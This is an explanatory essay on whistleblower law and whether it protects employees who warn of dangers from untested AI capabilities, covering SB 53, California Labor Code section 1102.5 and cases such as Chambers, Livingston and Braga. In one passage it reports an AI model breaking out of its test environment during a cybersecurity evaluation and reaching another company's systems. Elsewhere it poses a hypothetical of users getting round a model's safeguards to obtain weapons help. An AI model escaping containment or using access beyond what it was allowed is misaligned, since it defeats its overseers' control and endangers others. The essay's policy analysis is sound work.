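# Legal protection for people who warn of future harm: whistleblower standards and untested AI capabilities

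## What whistleblower law protects and why warnings about the future are a hard case

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who discloses evidence of wrongdoing inside an organisation. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer to punish that person for the disclosure. These laws are an exception to the general rule in most of the United States that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, describes the core case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. If the employer could freely dismiss that employee, other people would keep quiet, and the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some limits on the employer's freedom.

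Some warnings do not fit the core case. For example, an engineer may learn that a product could kill people when nobody has yet been harmed and no rule forbids selling it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Lawmakers have since had to decide whether the law should protect such people, and on what terms.

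The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). Federal law covers private companies only through statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railroad safety and food safety. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, notes that these laws vary significantly between sectors. State statutes fill some of the gaps. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but workers can seldom predict whether a court will apply that doctrine. California's statutes matter most for AI because most of the leading developers are headquartered there.

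### How a retaliation claim works

Whistleblower laws mostly operate after an employer has dismissed or demoted someone, who then sues or complains to an agency, seeking money or the old job back. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the Administrative Review Board, which hears whistleblower appeals within the US Department of Labor, set out what an employee must prove under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed that law in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to protect people who report corporate fraud, among others. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that they made a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which the law forbids punishment, that they were penalized, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the penalty. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, but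 it must meet a higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence.

The case of Wallen Lawson, who managed a sales territory for the paint manufacturer PPG, shows why the details matter. Lawson looked after PPG's products in Lowe's hardware stores. He alleged that his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Lawson was also missing his sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance plan that spring. Some months later, the company fired him.

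In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for the California Supreme Court that the trial court had used the wrong test. It had ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that his poor performance was a pretext for firing him. The pretext test rests on the assumption that an employer has one true reason for a dismissal, but there are often several. Under California's Labor Code, an employee need only show that whistleblowing contributed to the decision, even if legitimate reasons did too. The employer must then prove that the legitimate reasons would have been enough for the dismissal.

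Courts still disagree about how much whistleblowing must contribute to an employer's decision. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove "retaliatory intent", which it understood as something like animus. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, that court set aside his $903,300 verdict a second time, over a dissent, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority objected that a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower has let the whistleblowing affect the decision, even if it played no part in causing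 the dismissal. Most other federal appeals courts have used the looser wording, at least outside jury instructions. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in November 2025, according to the SCOTUSblog page for *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

All of this also applies to a person who warns of future harm. The special difficulty for that person is the earlier step of showing that the warning was a protected disclosure. If the law does not protect the warning, the statutory claim fails even if the employer admits that it fired the employee for giving it.

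### Reasonable belief

Most whistleblower laws protect reporters who had a reasonable belief, even if they were mistaken. The test is partly subjective, because the reporter must actually have believed that the information showed the wrong in question. It is also partly objective, because a reasonable person with the same training and experience, in the same circumstances, must have been able to believe it. California's phrase, "reasonable cause to believe", is a version of the same standard. Good faith is a looser standard that requires honesty but not objective grounds. How the law treats mistaken and malicious reports depends heavily on the difference between reasonable belief and good faith.

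The objective part of the test depends on the employee's education and expertise. The Administrative Review Board cited a case in which a court excused an employee's reliance on the employer's word because the employee had limited education, and remarked that a legal expert might face a higher standard. By the same reasoning, a court would compare an AI safety tester with other safety testers, which probably helps careful testers and hurts careless ones. An employee whose belief meets the test is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong, and even if they never explained the grounds for it to management.

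The same decision also covers warnings about the future. Two Parexel employees had complained of false reporting related to the Food and Drug Administration. An administrative law judge dismissed their claims, partly because they had not described an illegal act that had already taken place. The board ruled that this was an error, because the law protects a report of a violation "about to be committed" if the employee reasonably believes, from known facts, that it is likely to happen.

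Whistleblower law already protects some predictions, but under a statute of this kind the employee has to predict a breach of the law. Someone who foresees a disaster that would break no law cannot meet that test, however good the evidence.

### What may be reported, how sure the reporter must be, and who may be told

A whistleblower law must specify what people may report, how sure they must be, and whom they may tell. A law can be strong on one of these questions and weak on another, so the Institute for Law & AI can fairly describe California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, as "quite strong" and also find in it the most important gap that new legislation should fill.

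The text of section 1102.5, as published by FindLaw, covers reports of violations of any state or federal statute and of any local, state or federal rule. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The section expressly covers duty speech, meaning reports that an employee makes as part of the job, which is valuable to people whose job is to find faults. The permitted channels are government agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The section does not cover disclosures to the press or disclosures of trade secrets. It protects an employee who reports a breach of a minor local regulation, but not one who reports a lethal hazard that no regulation mentions.

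The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most computing-intensive AI models. It protects some reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law. The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which means roughly a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents may rely on this part of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds two standards of belief in the Act. An employee may report a suspected danger through the company's anonymous internal channel on good faith alone, but if the company identifies and punishes the employee, a retaliation claim requires reasonable cause. An employee could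 therefore use the channel as the Act allows and still have no remedy under that provision.

Some laws protect warnings about danger as well as reports of law-breaking. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302* protects federal employees who report what they reasonably believe to be evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Whistleblowing 101*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists this danger as one of five categories, alongside law-breaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste and abuse of authority. The standard covers a broad range of subjects, but this law does not protect workers at private AI companies. Illinois applies similar wording to all employees in the state and accepts a good-faith belief. New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to the public. In September 2026, the state's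 attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to the Fingerlakes1.com report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

### A warning with no broken law behind it

An example from the Institute for Law & AI tests all of these rules. Suppose a company's internal safety tests show that, with a little effort, a user can get round an AI model's safeguards and receive extremely effective help in making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, which breaks no law, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. The Institute says it "seems obvious" that the law should protect this employee, but section 1102.5 would not.

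When a warning doesn't involve a violation, the employee has no claim and the court has no standard for judging the warning. When someone reports a breach, a judge can read the rule and ask whether a reasonable person could have thought the company was breaking it. Without a rule, the judge has to assess the danger directly, in a field where experts disagree.

There is also no victim. The harm depends on a stranger wanting a weapon, getting access to the model and successfully using what it provides. The employee can describe what the model did in the test, but cannot say how many people will die, or whether anyone will. This is a problem for any standard based on the size of the harm. In its analysis of SB 53, the Institute warns that AI risks are "novel and probabilistic" and that a high threshold that is hard to calculate may deter the people it is meant to help.

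A new AI capability also has no history of accidents from which to estimate the odds of harm, whereas an engineer who warns about a bridge can point to other bridges that fell. The risk can still be real. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear what protection an employee would have had who foresaw this and told a government body. Such an employee would have had little precedent to cite.

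Finally, the evidence is inside the company. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to good practice, argue that employees can detect AI risks much better than any outside regulator could, because few outsiders understand the technology. They add that in other industries whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are a good reason to value insiders, but they concern fraud that had already happened, so they don't measure how often predictions of harm come true. Secrecy makes an insider's warning valuable but also hard for anyone else to check, especially when nondisclosure agreements discourage the employee from showing the evidence.

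### Three positions

The law could protect only reports that an employer has broken the law or is about to break it. It could also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not any law forbids the conduct. Or it could protect warnings of any credible risk, meaning one supported by identifiable evidence and an explanation of how the harm would happen, even if its probability is low or unknown. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), sent to a California working group on AI policy, suggested the danger standard as one possible approach, modeled on the law that protects federal employees.

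Much of the disagreement is about who should decide that something is dangerous enough. If protection requires a violation, legislators and regulators have already decided, and both company and employee can look up the rule. The wider standards leave part of the decision to the employee, and later to a court. The choice of standard may matter little where the rules are well developed, but in AI, where they lag behind the technology, the protection of the employee in the example may depend entirely on it.

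People who accept that much can still disagree about probability. The tester's warning is quite specific about what the model can do but vague about whether anyone will exploit it, so much depends on whether a small or unknown chance of a very large harm counts as "substantial". Deciding that involves judging which mistake is worse. A false alarm can damage a company's reputation, expose its secrets and take up investigators' time. Silence may lead to deaths, though nobody can say in advance how many or how often.

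A legislature could also pair a lower danger standard with limits on who may receive reports. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if companies fear for their trade secrets, the law could protect only reports made to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. This would do little good unless the office could act on the reports. Under SB 53, employees may report to California's attorney general, who, on the Institute's reading, has no clear mandate to intervene when the company has broken no law.

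## The case for protecting only reports of law-breaking

People who would protect only reports of law-breaking can argue that a report does the public little good, and so should not be protected, if it reaches an official who has no power to act on it. When someone has broken a law, there is usually an agency or a prosecutor whose job is to enforce it.

Supporters of this limit can also argue from democracy. Legislators have debated and voted on what companies may not do. If a judge protects an employee who denounces conduct that the legislature left lawful, the company is burdened for doing something it was free to do, since it must keep employing someone who has told the authorities that its business is dangerous. This argument is weaker than it looks, because protecting a warning only stops the company from punishing the person who gave it. A legislature can also choose to protect warnings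 of danger in general terms, as Congress did for federal employees, and a judge who applies such a law is not bypassing the legislature.

The practical arguments are stronger, and employers have made them in court. In December 2006 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a federation of businesses, filed the *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, supporting the drug company Wyeth against a former employee who was suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Chamber accepted that insiders can serve as an "early warning signal" and give managers time to correct a fraud. It objected to protecting employees who have an ordinary disagreement at work and whose lawyers later work out how it might have led to a breach. The Chamber argued that the law would then cover almost any management decision at a public company, and that people with real evidence of fraud "would have to wait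 in line". The statute lists particular fraud laws, but most of the Chamber's reasons would also apply to a rule protecting reports that any law was broken.

One reason to protect only reports of law-breaking is that judges can apply such a rule. The Chamber wanted an objective test, which a judge can often apply without a trial by comparing the employee's complaint with the text of the law. A dispute about whether an AI model is dangerous would usually need a trial, with experts on each side. Employers also know in advance which complaints they must not punish.

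The Institute for Law & AI, which wants wider protection, explains the worry about secrets well. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A rule limited to violations exposes secrets only for a purpose that legislators have approved. Federal law draws a similar line, excusing an employee who confides a trade secret to officials only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation. Most of this worry is about who receives the information, though, since a competitor gains nothing when an employee reports a lawful danger to a secure government office but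 may learn a great deal from evidence of a crime posted online.

### How section 1102.5 applies the rule

California's section 1102.5 comes close to protecting only reports of law-breaking, since protection depends on a suspected violation and the court doesn't consider how much harm the violation would do.

Within that limit, the section protects employees broadly. The California Labor Code (2026) forbids employers even to adopt a policy that prevents employees from making these reports. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers from the state's chamber of commerce, warns that the section also covers an employee who has reported nothing, if the employer retaliates because it believes the employee may make a report. A separate subsection protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. That subsection plainly covers future violations,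 but the one on disclosures refers to information that "discloses a violation" and doesn't expressly mention future ones.

The section has weaknesses unrelated to the violation rule. It covers employees but not contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies often use contractors for safety testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages.

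Even California's general labor law does not protect only reports of law-breaking. A notice to staff from CSUDH, a state university, lists unsafe working conditions as something an employee may report, alongside violations of statutes and regulations. That exception concerns employees' health and safety, so it would not help someone who warns that the employer's product may kill people outside the company.

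### Violations that have not happened yet

A rule about law-breaking can still protect some predictions, and courts have disagreed about how many. The Fourth Circuit took a strict view in *Livingston v. Wyeth Inc* (2008), the case in which the Chamber filed its brief. Mark Livingston was responsible for staff training at a Wyeth plant in Sanford, North Carolina, that made vaccine components. Wyeth had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the plant would have a new training system by September 30, 2002. In July, Livingston warned managers that several departments were not ready for an internal audit. He wrote that if Wyeth did not fully disclose this, it would be giving false information to auditors, including the FDA. Wyeth fired him in December, less than a week after he threatened to have the police remove the head of human resources from a holiday party. Livingston argued that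 Wyeth had really fired him for his complaints, and that concealing the training problems would have defrauded shareholders.

Two of the three judges ruled against him. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation, and the majority read the present tense to mean that the violation must have happened already or be in progress. A belief that one is "about to happen upon some future contingency" does not count. The majority also noted that before anyone broke the securities laws, the plant would have had to miss its date, fail to produce an acceptable plan for finishing late, and then lie about it. Even then, the lie would have mattered to investors only if training records at one plant were important to a company with more than two dozen plants and $14 billion in revenue.

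Judge Michael, who dissented, agreed that pure conjecture about the future deserves no protection. He would have protected a reasonable belief that a violation "was taking shape", that a plan to commit one was in motion, or that one was likely. He also thought the majority had read the evidence in Wyeth's favor when the law required reading it in Livingston's. On his reading, the plant's director had told Livingston not to report the problems to headquarters, and the company's own investigator had found that supervisors were recording workers as trained when they were not.

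The majority remarked that Livingston's prediction was wrong because the plant met its date, which the dissent disputed. Judge Michael answered that a belief can be reasonable and still be mistaken. This matters for warnings about the future because if managers listen to a warning and fix the problem, the harm does not happen, and a court that judges by results may conclude that the employee was speculating.

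Three years later, in *Sylvester*, the Administrative Review Board took a broader view and protected reports of violations that an employee reasonably believes are likely to happen. It reasoned that Congress wanted to stop fraud "in its earliest stages" as well as expose it afterwards. The board did not say that *Livingston* was wrong, but noted that the Fourth Circuit had decided that case on its merits and that the alleged misconduct was different. The employers' lawyers O'Brien and Keating told clients in *New SOX Decision Expands Scope of Protection to General Complaints of Corporate Fraud* (2011) that the ruling "dramatically broadens the scope of protected activity", mainly because employees no longer had to connect their complaints so precisely to a listed law.

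It is unclear which reading would win today. Another federal appeals court has since protected an employee who reasonably believed that managers were taking actions that could break an anti-fraud law. The Fourth Circuit took its rule about future violations from *Jordan v. Alternative Resources Corp.* (2006), a case about racist remarks at work, and the full court partly overruled *Jordan* in 2015. But the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the board's opinion now carries less weight.

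In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information that they reasonably believe tends to show that someone "is likely to fail to comply" with a legal obligation. The leading case on the word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in November 2003. According to Edwards in *Public interest disclosures*, Kraus was a consultant whom Penna supplied to a client planning redundancies. He told one of the client's directors that the plan could breach employment law and lead to claims for unfair dismissal. The client ended the arrangement, blaming his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm.

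Kraus lost after saying only that the employer could break the law. According to Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up*, the tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk, and that the information should tend to show that a breach is more probable than not. This is awkward because advisers are supposed to say "could" when that is all they know. Livingston had a similar problem, since the majority relied on the fact that he wrote about what would happen "if" Wyeth failed to disclose. Under both decisions, a careful person who states the uncertainty is less likely to be protected than someone who exaggerates.

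*Boulding v Land Securities Trillium (Media Services) Ltd* (2006), a case about uncertified electrical equipment, made it harder still for workers to show that a breach was likely. The tribunal held that the worker's opinion alone did not settle whether the employer would have ignored the complaint, and that the court below should have heard evidence about how the employer would have responded. An employer can therefore argue that no breach was likely if it can show it would have fixed the problem. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc*, the worker's claim failed because nothing he disclosed tended to show a likely breach.

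*Kraus* also held that a worker has no protection if the legal obligation doesn't exist, even if the worker reasonably believed it did. The Court of Appeal rejected that part in 2007, in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*. Barnett (2007), reporting the decision, noted that critics had often attacked the earlier rule. After *Babula*, a British worker can be wrong about the law as well as the facts and still be protected, so long as the belief is reasonable. American whistleblower laws also protect workers who are mistaken, and New York has abandoned a rule that protected employees only if a violation had actually occurred. The Chamber was stricter about mistakes of law, arguing that a belief isn't reasonable if the law gives no reasonable basis for thinking that the conduct is a violation.

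The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur". It applies to EU law in listed areas such as product safety, public health and the environment, and member states may extend it to other areas. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without contradicting their wording, so the directive covers some behavior that a company's lawyers would call legal. People who report may rely on reasonable suspicions, and need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true.

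Only the British test converts easily into a number, a probability above 50%. The Administrative Review Board did not define "likely", so an American employee cannot tell whether a one-in-three chance is enough. The Directive's "very likely" sounds stricter than either, though its allowance for suspicions may help a reporter whose evidence is incomplete. The Fourth Circuit's test is mostly about timing, so a breach almost certain to happen next year might not count if nobody has begun it.

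All of these tests are hard to meet when the breach depends on a series of events. In its brief, the Chamber counted five steps between Livingston's warning and a securities violation. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33%. A warning can therefore be sensible at every step and still fall below the British threshold of more than 50%. To meet that threshold, each step would need a chance of more than 87%.

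The tests also don't depend on how serious the breach would be. A worker who reports a 60% chance that the employer will break a minor record-keeping rule can meet the British standard, but one who reports a 10% chance of an unlawful release that would kill thousands of people cannot, at least by relying on the breach. British law protects reports of danger separately, as the text quoted in *Mr David Raw v Force Contracting Services Ltd* (2025) shows, but the danger must also be "likely".

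### New duties for new technology

When no law covers a technology, people who would protect only reports of law-breaking can propose that the legislature require companies to test their products for serious dangers, report what they find, and describe the dangers truthfully. A company that hid a danger would then be breaking the law, and an ordinary whistleblower statute would protect an employee who revealed it.

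SB 53 does some of this by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because section 1102.5 covers every state statute, any employee of such a company can report a breach of these duties, including employees who don't work on safety. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the Act's "major success". Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, when its own tests show the opposite. An employee who worked on the tests doesn't have to predict whether anyone will make a weapon, because a court can compare the announcement with the test results the employee has.

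This approach also directs reports to someone who can act on them. A large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the attorney general has a reason to investigate and the company has a reason to correct its statement.

Livingston's case shows how much depends on which laws a whistleblower statute covers. FDA regulations require drug manufacturers to train their workers, and if Judge Michael read the evidence correctly, the plant was already breaking those regulations when Livingston complained. Livingston lost largely because Sarbanes-Oxley required him to connect the training records to a fraud on shareholders. Meindertsma and Kirk (2008), in *Whistleblowers Under SOX*, observed that the ruling leaves even employees who report formal compliance problems unprotected, unless they can show a link to shareholder fraud or the securities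 laws. Under a statute like section 1102.5, which covers any federal regulation, he could have relied on the training rules and might not have needed to predict anything. Wyeth could still have made its argument about the holiday party.

### Where no duty exists yet

Duties to tell the truth do little for an employee when the company is honest. If the developer in the bioweapons example publishes its test results accurately, follows its own framework and releases the model anyway, the employee has no false statement to report. A company that promises little in its framework can also follow it easily. An employee who thinks the company's promises are too weak to prevent a disaster is criticizing a policy, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect that.

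Legal duties also cover only the dangers that legislators thought of. The Institute for Law & AI criticized an early draft of SB 53 with the example of a model that gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The final Act has much the same gap, because its list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A developer could make false statements about its tests of this ability without breaking SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk. The statements might still break consumer-protection or securities law, in which case section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported them. If the company said nothing about the tests, the employee would probably have no violation to report.

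An employee who knows the law may be worse off than one who doesn't, because reasonable-belief tests require the reporter to actually believe there is a violation. Suppose two testers report the same dangerous result to a state agency. One assumes that releasing such a model must be illegal, and a court might find that assumption reasonable. The other has learned from a lawyer that no law forbids it, and so cannot claim to have reported a breach.

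A legislature could close the gap with a general duty like the one in US workplace safety law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If AI developers owed a similar duty to the public, a tester could report a breach of it. But a court would then have to decide whether the danger was serious enough to breach the duty, and protecting only reports of law-breaking is supposed to keep that scientific dispute out of court. The broader the duty, the less this rule would differ from one that protects reports of danger.

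That leaves specific duties, which legislators can write only after they learn about a danger. In AI, the people who learn about it first usually work for the developers. One of them might be willing to explain the danger at a legislative hearing on whether the state needs a new law. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body holding a hearing but, as with every other disclosure, only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. An employee who testified that a lawful practice was dangerous, and that the legislature should forbid it, would not meet that condition.

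## The case for protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger

An employee who testifies that a lawful practice is dangerous has no protection under section 1102.5, but a federal civil servant who did the same would be protected. The *Civil Service Reform Act of 1978*, which gave federal whistleblowers their first statutory protection, lists a "substantial and specific danger" as an alternative to law-breaking, so a federal employee does not have to identify a broken rule.

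*Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (Whitaker and Schmerling, 1998) quotes the Senate committee behind the rule on whom it wanted to help: a Pentagon employee who discloses billions of dollars in cost overruns, an official who discloses widespread fraud, and a nuclear engineer who questions the safety of certain plants. The engineer may know of no violation. In two examples that judges still rely on, the committee said the law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains in general terms that the agency is not doing enough for the environment.

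Nobody needs to have been hurt in either example. But only the engineer has identified a specific thing and said what is wrong with it, so another engineer can check. Even if no rule was broken, a judge can examine how bad the harm would be and how definite the danger is.

Another reason for the standard is that the employer sometimes writes the rules. In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court remarked that Congress passed the federal whistleblower law because it did not trust agencies to regulate whistleblowers in their own ranks. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework is in a somewhat similar position, since its employees can report a breach of the framework but not a weakness in it. One objection is that the public has a claim on what civil servants know because they work for the public, and a private company's staff do not. That distinction is fair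 for waste and mismanagement, where the public's money is at stake, but it is less convincing for dangers, which threaten the public whoever the employer is.

The wording did not help many people at first. Whitaker and Schmerling report that the share of federal employees who kept quiet about wrongdoing for fear of reprisal almost doubled between 1980 and 1983. In 1988, President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made claims easier to win, objecting that employees who were not genuine whistleblowers could use it to delay or avoid proper discipline. Congress passed a revised version, the Whistleblower Protection Act, the next year. Between 1989 and 1993, fewer than 20% of the employees who took cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, succeeded. These figures cover every kind of disclosure, so they are weak evidence about warnings of danger in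 particular.

### The police chief's warnings

The leading case on the meaning of "substantial and specific danger" is that of Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the United States Park Police in 2002. Her officers patrolled the National Mall and parks and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that she had too few officers and that this put the public at risk. On the day the article appeared, her supervisor, Donald Murphy, restricted her contact with the press. He put her on leave three days later, and the Department of the Interior dismissed her in July 2004.

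The Board ruled against her, calling her remarks a "classic policy disagreement". It reasoned that an employee who disagrees with a policy is protected only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. That standard would have protected very few warnings of danger, because a reasonable person can nearly always defend an agency's budget.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, rejected this test in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). The Board had borrowed it from cases about gross mismanagement, which the statute lists separately. The court accepted that deciding how to spend a police budget is a management decision, and that any such decision leaves somebody less safe. But an employee who describes the consequences of the decision may still be disclosing a danger. Judge Mayer, who would have ruled against Chambers, agreed on this point. He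 wrote that if a legitimate policy creates a substantial and specific danger, employees may disclose it without fear of reprisal, however carefully policymakers have studied it.

The court then gave three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough. The first is the likelihood of harm. The court said the law should not protect a disclosure if the harm could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions". The second is timing, since a harm likely to happen soon counts for much more than one in the distant future. The third is the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences. The court linked likelihood and timing to the word "specific", and consequences to "substantial".

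Linking probability to specificity could matter a great deal because the statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. If a low probability makes a danger unspecific, no number of potential deaths can make up for it, because deaths count only toward whether the danger is substantial. But judges often weigh factors together, and a judge who did that here could find that a very large harm makes up for a low probability. The court did not say which approach it meant, or how low a probability would disqualify a danger.

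The reactor example suggests that the strict reading is wrong. Serious reactor accidents are rare, and a weak cooling system may matter only after something else has failed. Even if the defect raised the chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, a meltdown would still be improbable. Yet the Senate committee chose this engineer as its model of someone the law should protect.

The court also repeated a statement from an earlier case, *Herman v. Department of Justice*, that the law does not protect the disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". It makes more sense to read this as distinguishing a danger that exists now from one that may come to exist, because a danger is a harm that may come later, and a literal reading would exclude almost everything. The defect in the cooling system exists today, even if the meltdown never happens. Similarly, a tester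 who has watched an AI model give useful help with a weapon is reporting a present danger, while a colleague who expects next year's model to do so is reporting one that may arise.

Judge Mayer, dissenting, thought that Chambers had already failed to meet the standard. Apart from what she said about the parkway, much of her warning was about what criminals might do in parks with too few officers, and he called these people "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors". This part of his dissent matters for any warning about misuse, because the harm depends on a stranger's decision.

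### An accident that had already happened

When the case came back, the Merit Systems Protection Board (2009) ruled against Chambers again, although its two members disagreed about why. Chairman McPhie would have protected two of the remarks the department had punished. In one, Chambers said traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. In the other, she said there were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces. McPhie would not have protected a remark about unarmed guards at the monuments. Vice Chairman Rose would have protected none of the remarks.

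In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that the law protected Chambers's remark about the parkway. The court said that more traffic accidents are a serious danger to the public, and that she had identified the harm and its cause, the cut from four officers to two. Her expertise in public safety made her belief reasonable, and Murphy himself had acknowledged that staffing could affect traffic safety. The court added that the danger was not speculative, because it "had already occurred".

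The three factors are about future harm, but the court had applied them to accidents that had already happened, which need no test of likelihood. The court did write that a harm likely to result in the reasonably foreseeable future can also qualify. But the only future danger that qualified in the decision was that more accidents would probably follow the earlier ones.

The court did not rule on the other warnings because one protected remark was enough to defeat the whole charge. The department had put all three remarks into one charge supported by a single specification, and the Board may not split a charge of that kind. This was an efficient way to decide the case, but unfortunately it may leave warnings that depend on prediction without a ruling, because a court that needs only one protected statement has good reason to choose the most certain one.

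The court ruled against Chambers on another remark, her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. She argued that the figure was part of her explanation, because the lack of money caused the shortage of officers and the shortage caused the danger. The court replied that the figure itself disclosed no danger, as she had admitted. An employee who explains a hazard fully may therefore be protected for some sentences of the explanation but not others. The court sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the department would have dismissed her anyway, and in January 2011 the Board ordered the department to reinstate her.

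### The body-armor designer

The 2010 opinion listed four earlier cases in which, the court said, employees had given enough detail about a past or impending harm. Two concerned people who were already ill. One employee had coughed up blood because of the agency's sandblasting, and another had irritated skin, eyes and nose, which he attributed to residue from missiles that workers were taking apart.

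*Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008) involved something closer to a warning about the future. Johnston worked for an agency that transported nuclear weapons and objected to a proposal to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience. Because it was only a proposal, Johnston could not point to any accident it had caused. The court found that the complaint described the risks in enough detail for the Board to hear the case, but Johnston still had to prove the claim. In *Phan v. HHS* (2023), the Federal Circuit quoted *Johnston* for the rule that vague or conclusory allegations are not enough even to begin a claim.

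The remaining case is the closest to a warning about an untested product. Ceasar Braga designed protective clothing for soldiers who cleared anti-personnel mines, including chaps to stop fragments, eye protection and blast-resistant overboots. He warned that the real threat from mines greatly exceeded the level the Army had told him to design for, and that soldiers who relied on the armor could be killed or maimed. He did not have to wait for a soldier to die wearing the armor before reporting the danger. Both *Chambers* opinions treat his complaint as an example of a substantial and specific danger, and Judge Mayer's contrasts it with Chambers's own complaint.

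Braga ultimately lost his case. The Board had sent it back for findings on whether he reasonably believed what he said, and the Federal Circuit upheld his dismissal in *Ceasar Braga, Petitioner, v. Department of the Army, Respondent* (1993). According to the opinion, the administrative judge found that Braga had told the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals, and senior officers including General Colin Powell that the Army was going to use the clothing in high-intensity combat. The evidence did not support this. Officials had made it clear at meetings he attended, and had told him several times, that soldiers would use the clothing only against low-level dangers. The judge concluded that he did not reasonably believe he was disclosing a danger. The Army also had another reason to dismiss him. It had given him 22 tasks over about five months to show that he could improve,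 and he had completed two of them, both late.

Braga warned that the armor would not stop certain blasts and that soldiers would face those blasts while wearing it. He lost on the second claim. An employer can therefore weaken a warning by assuring the employee about where and how people will use the product, and the employee then needs evidence that the assurances are wrong. An AI company might tell a tester that only vetted customers will have access to a model. The tester would be in a much stronger position with a document showing plans for a wider release than with doubts alone.

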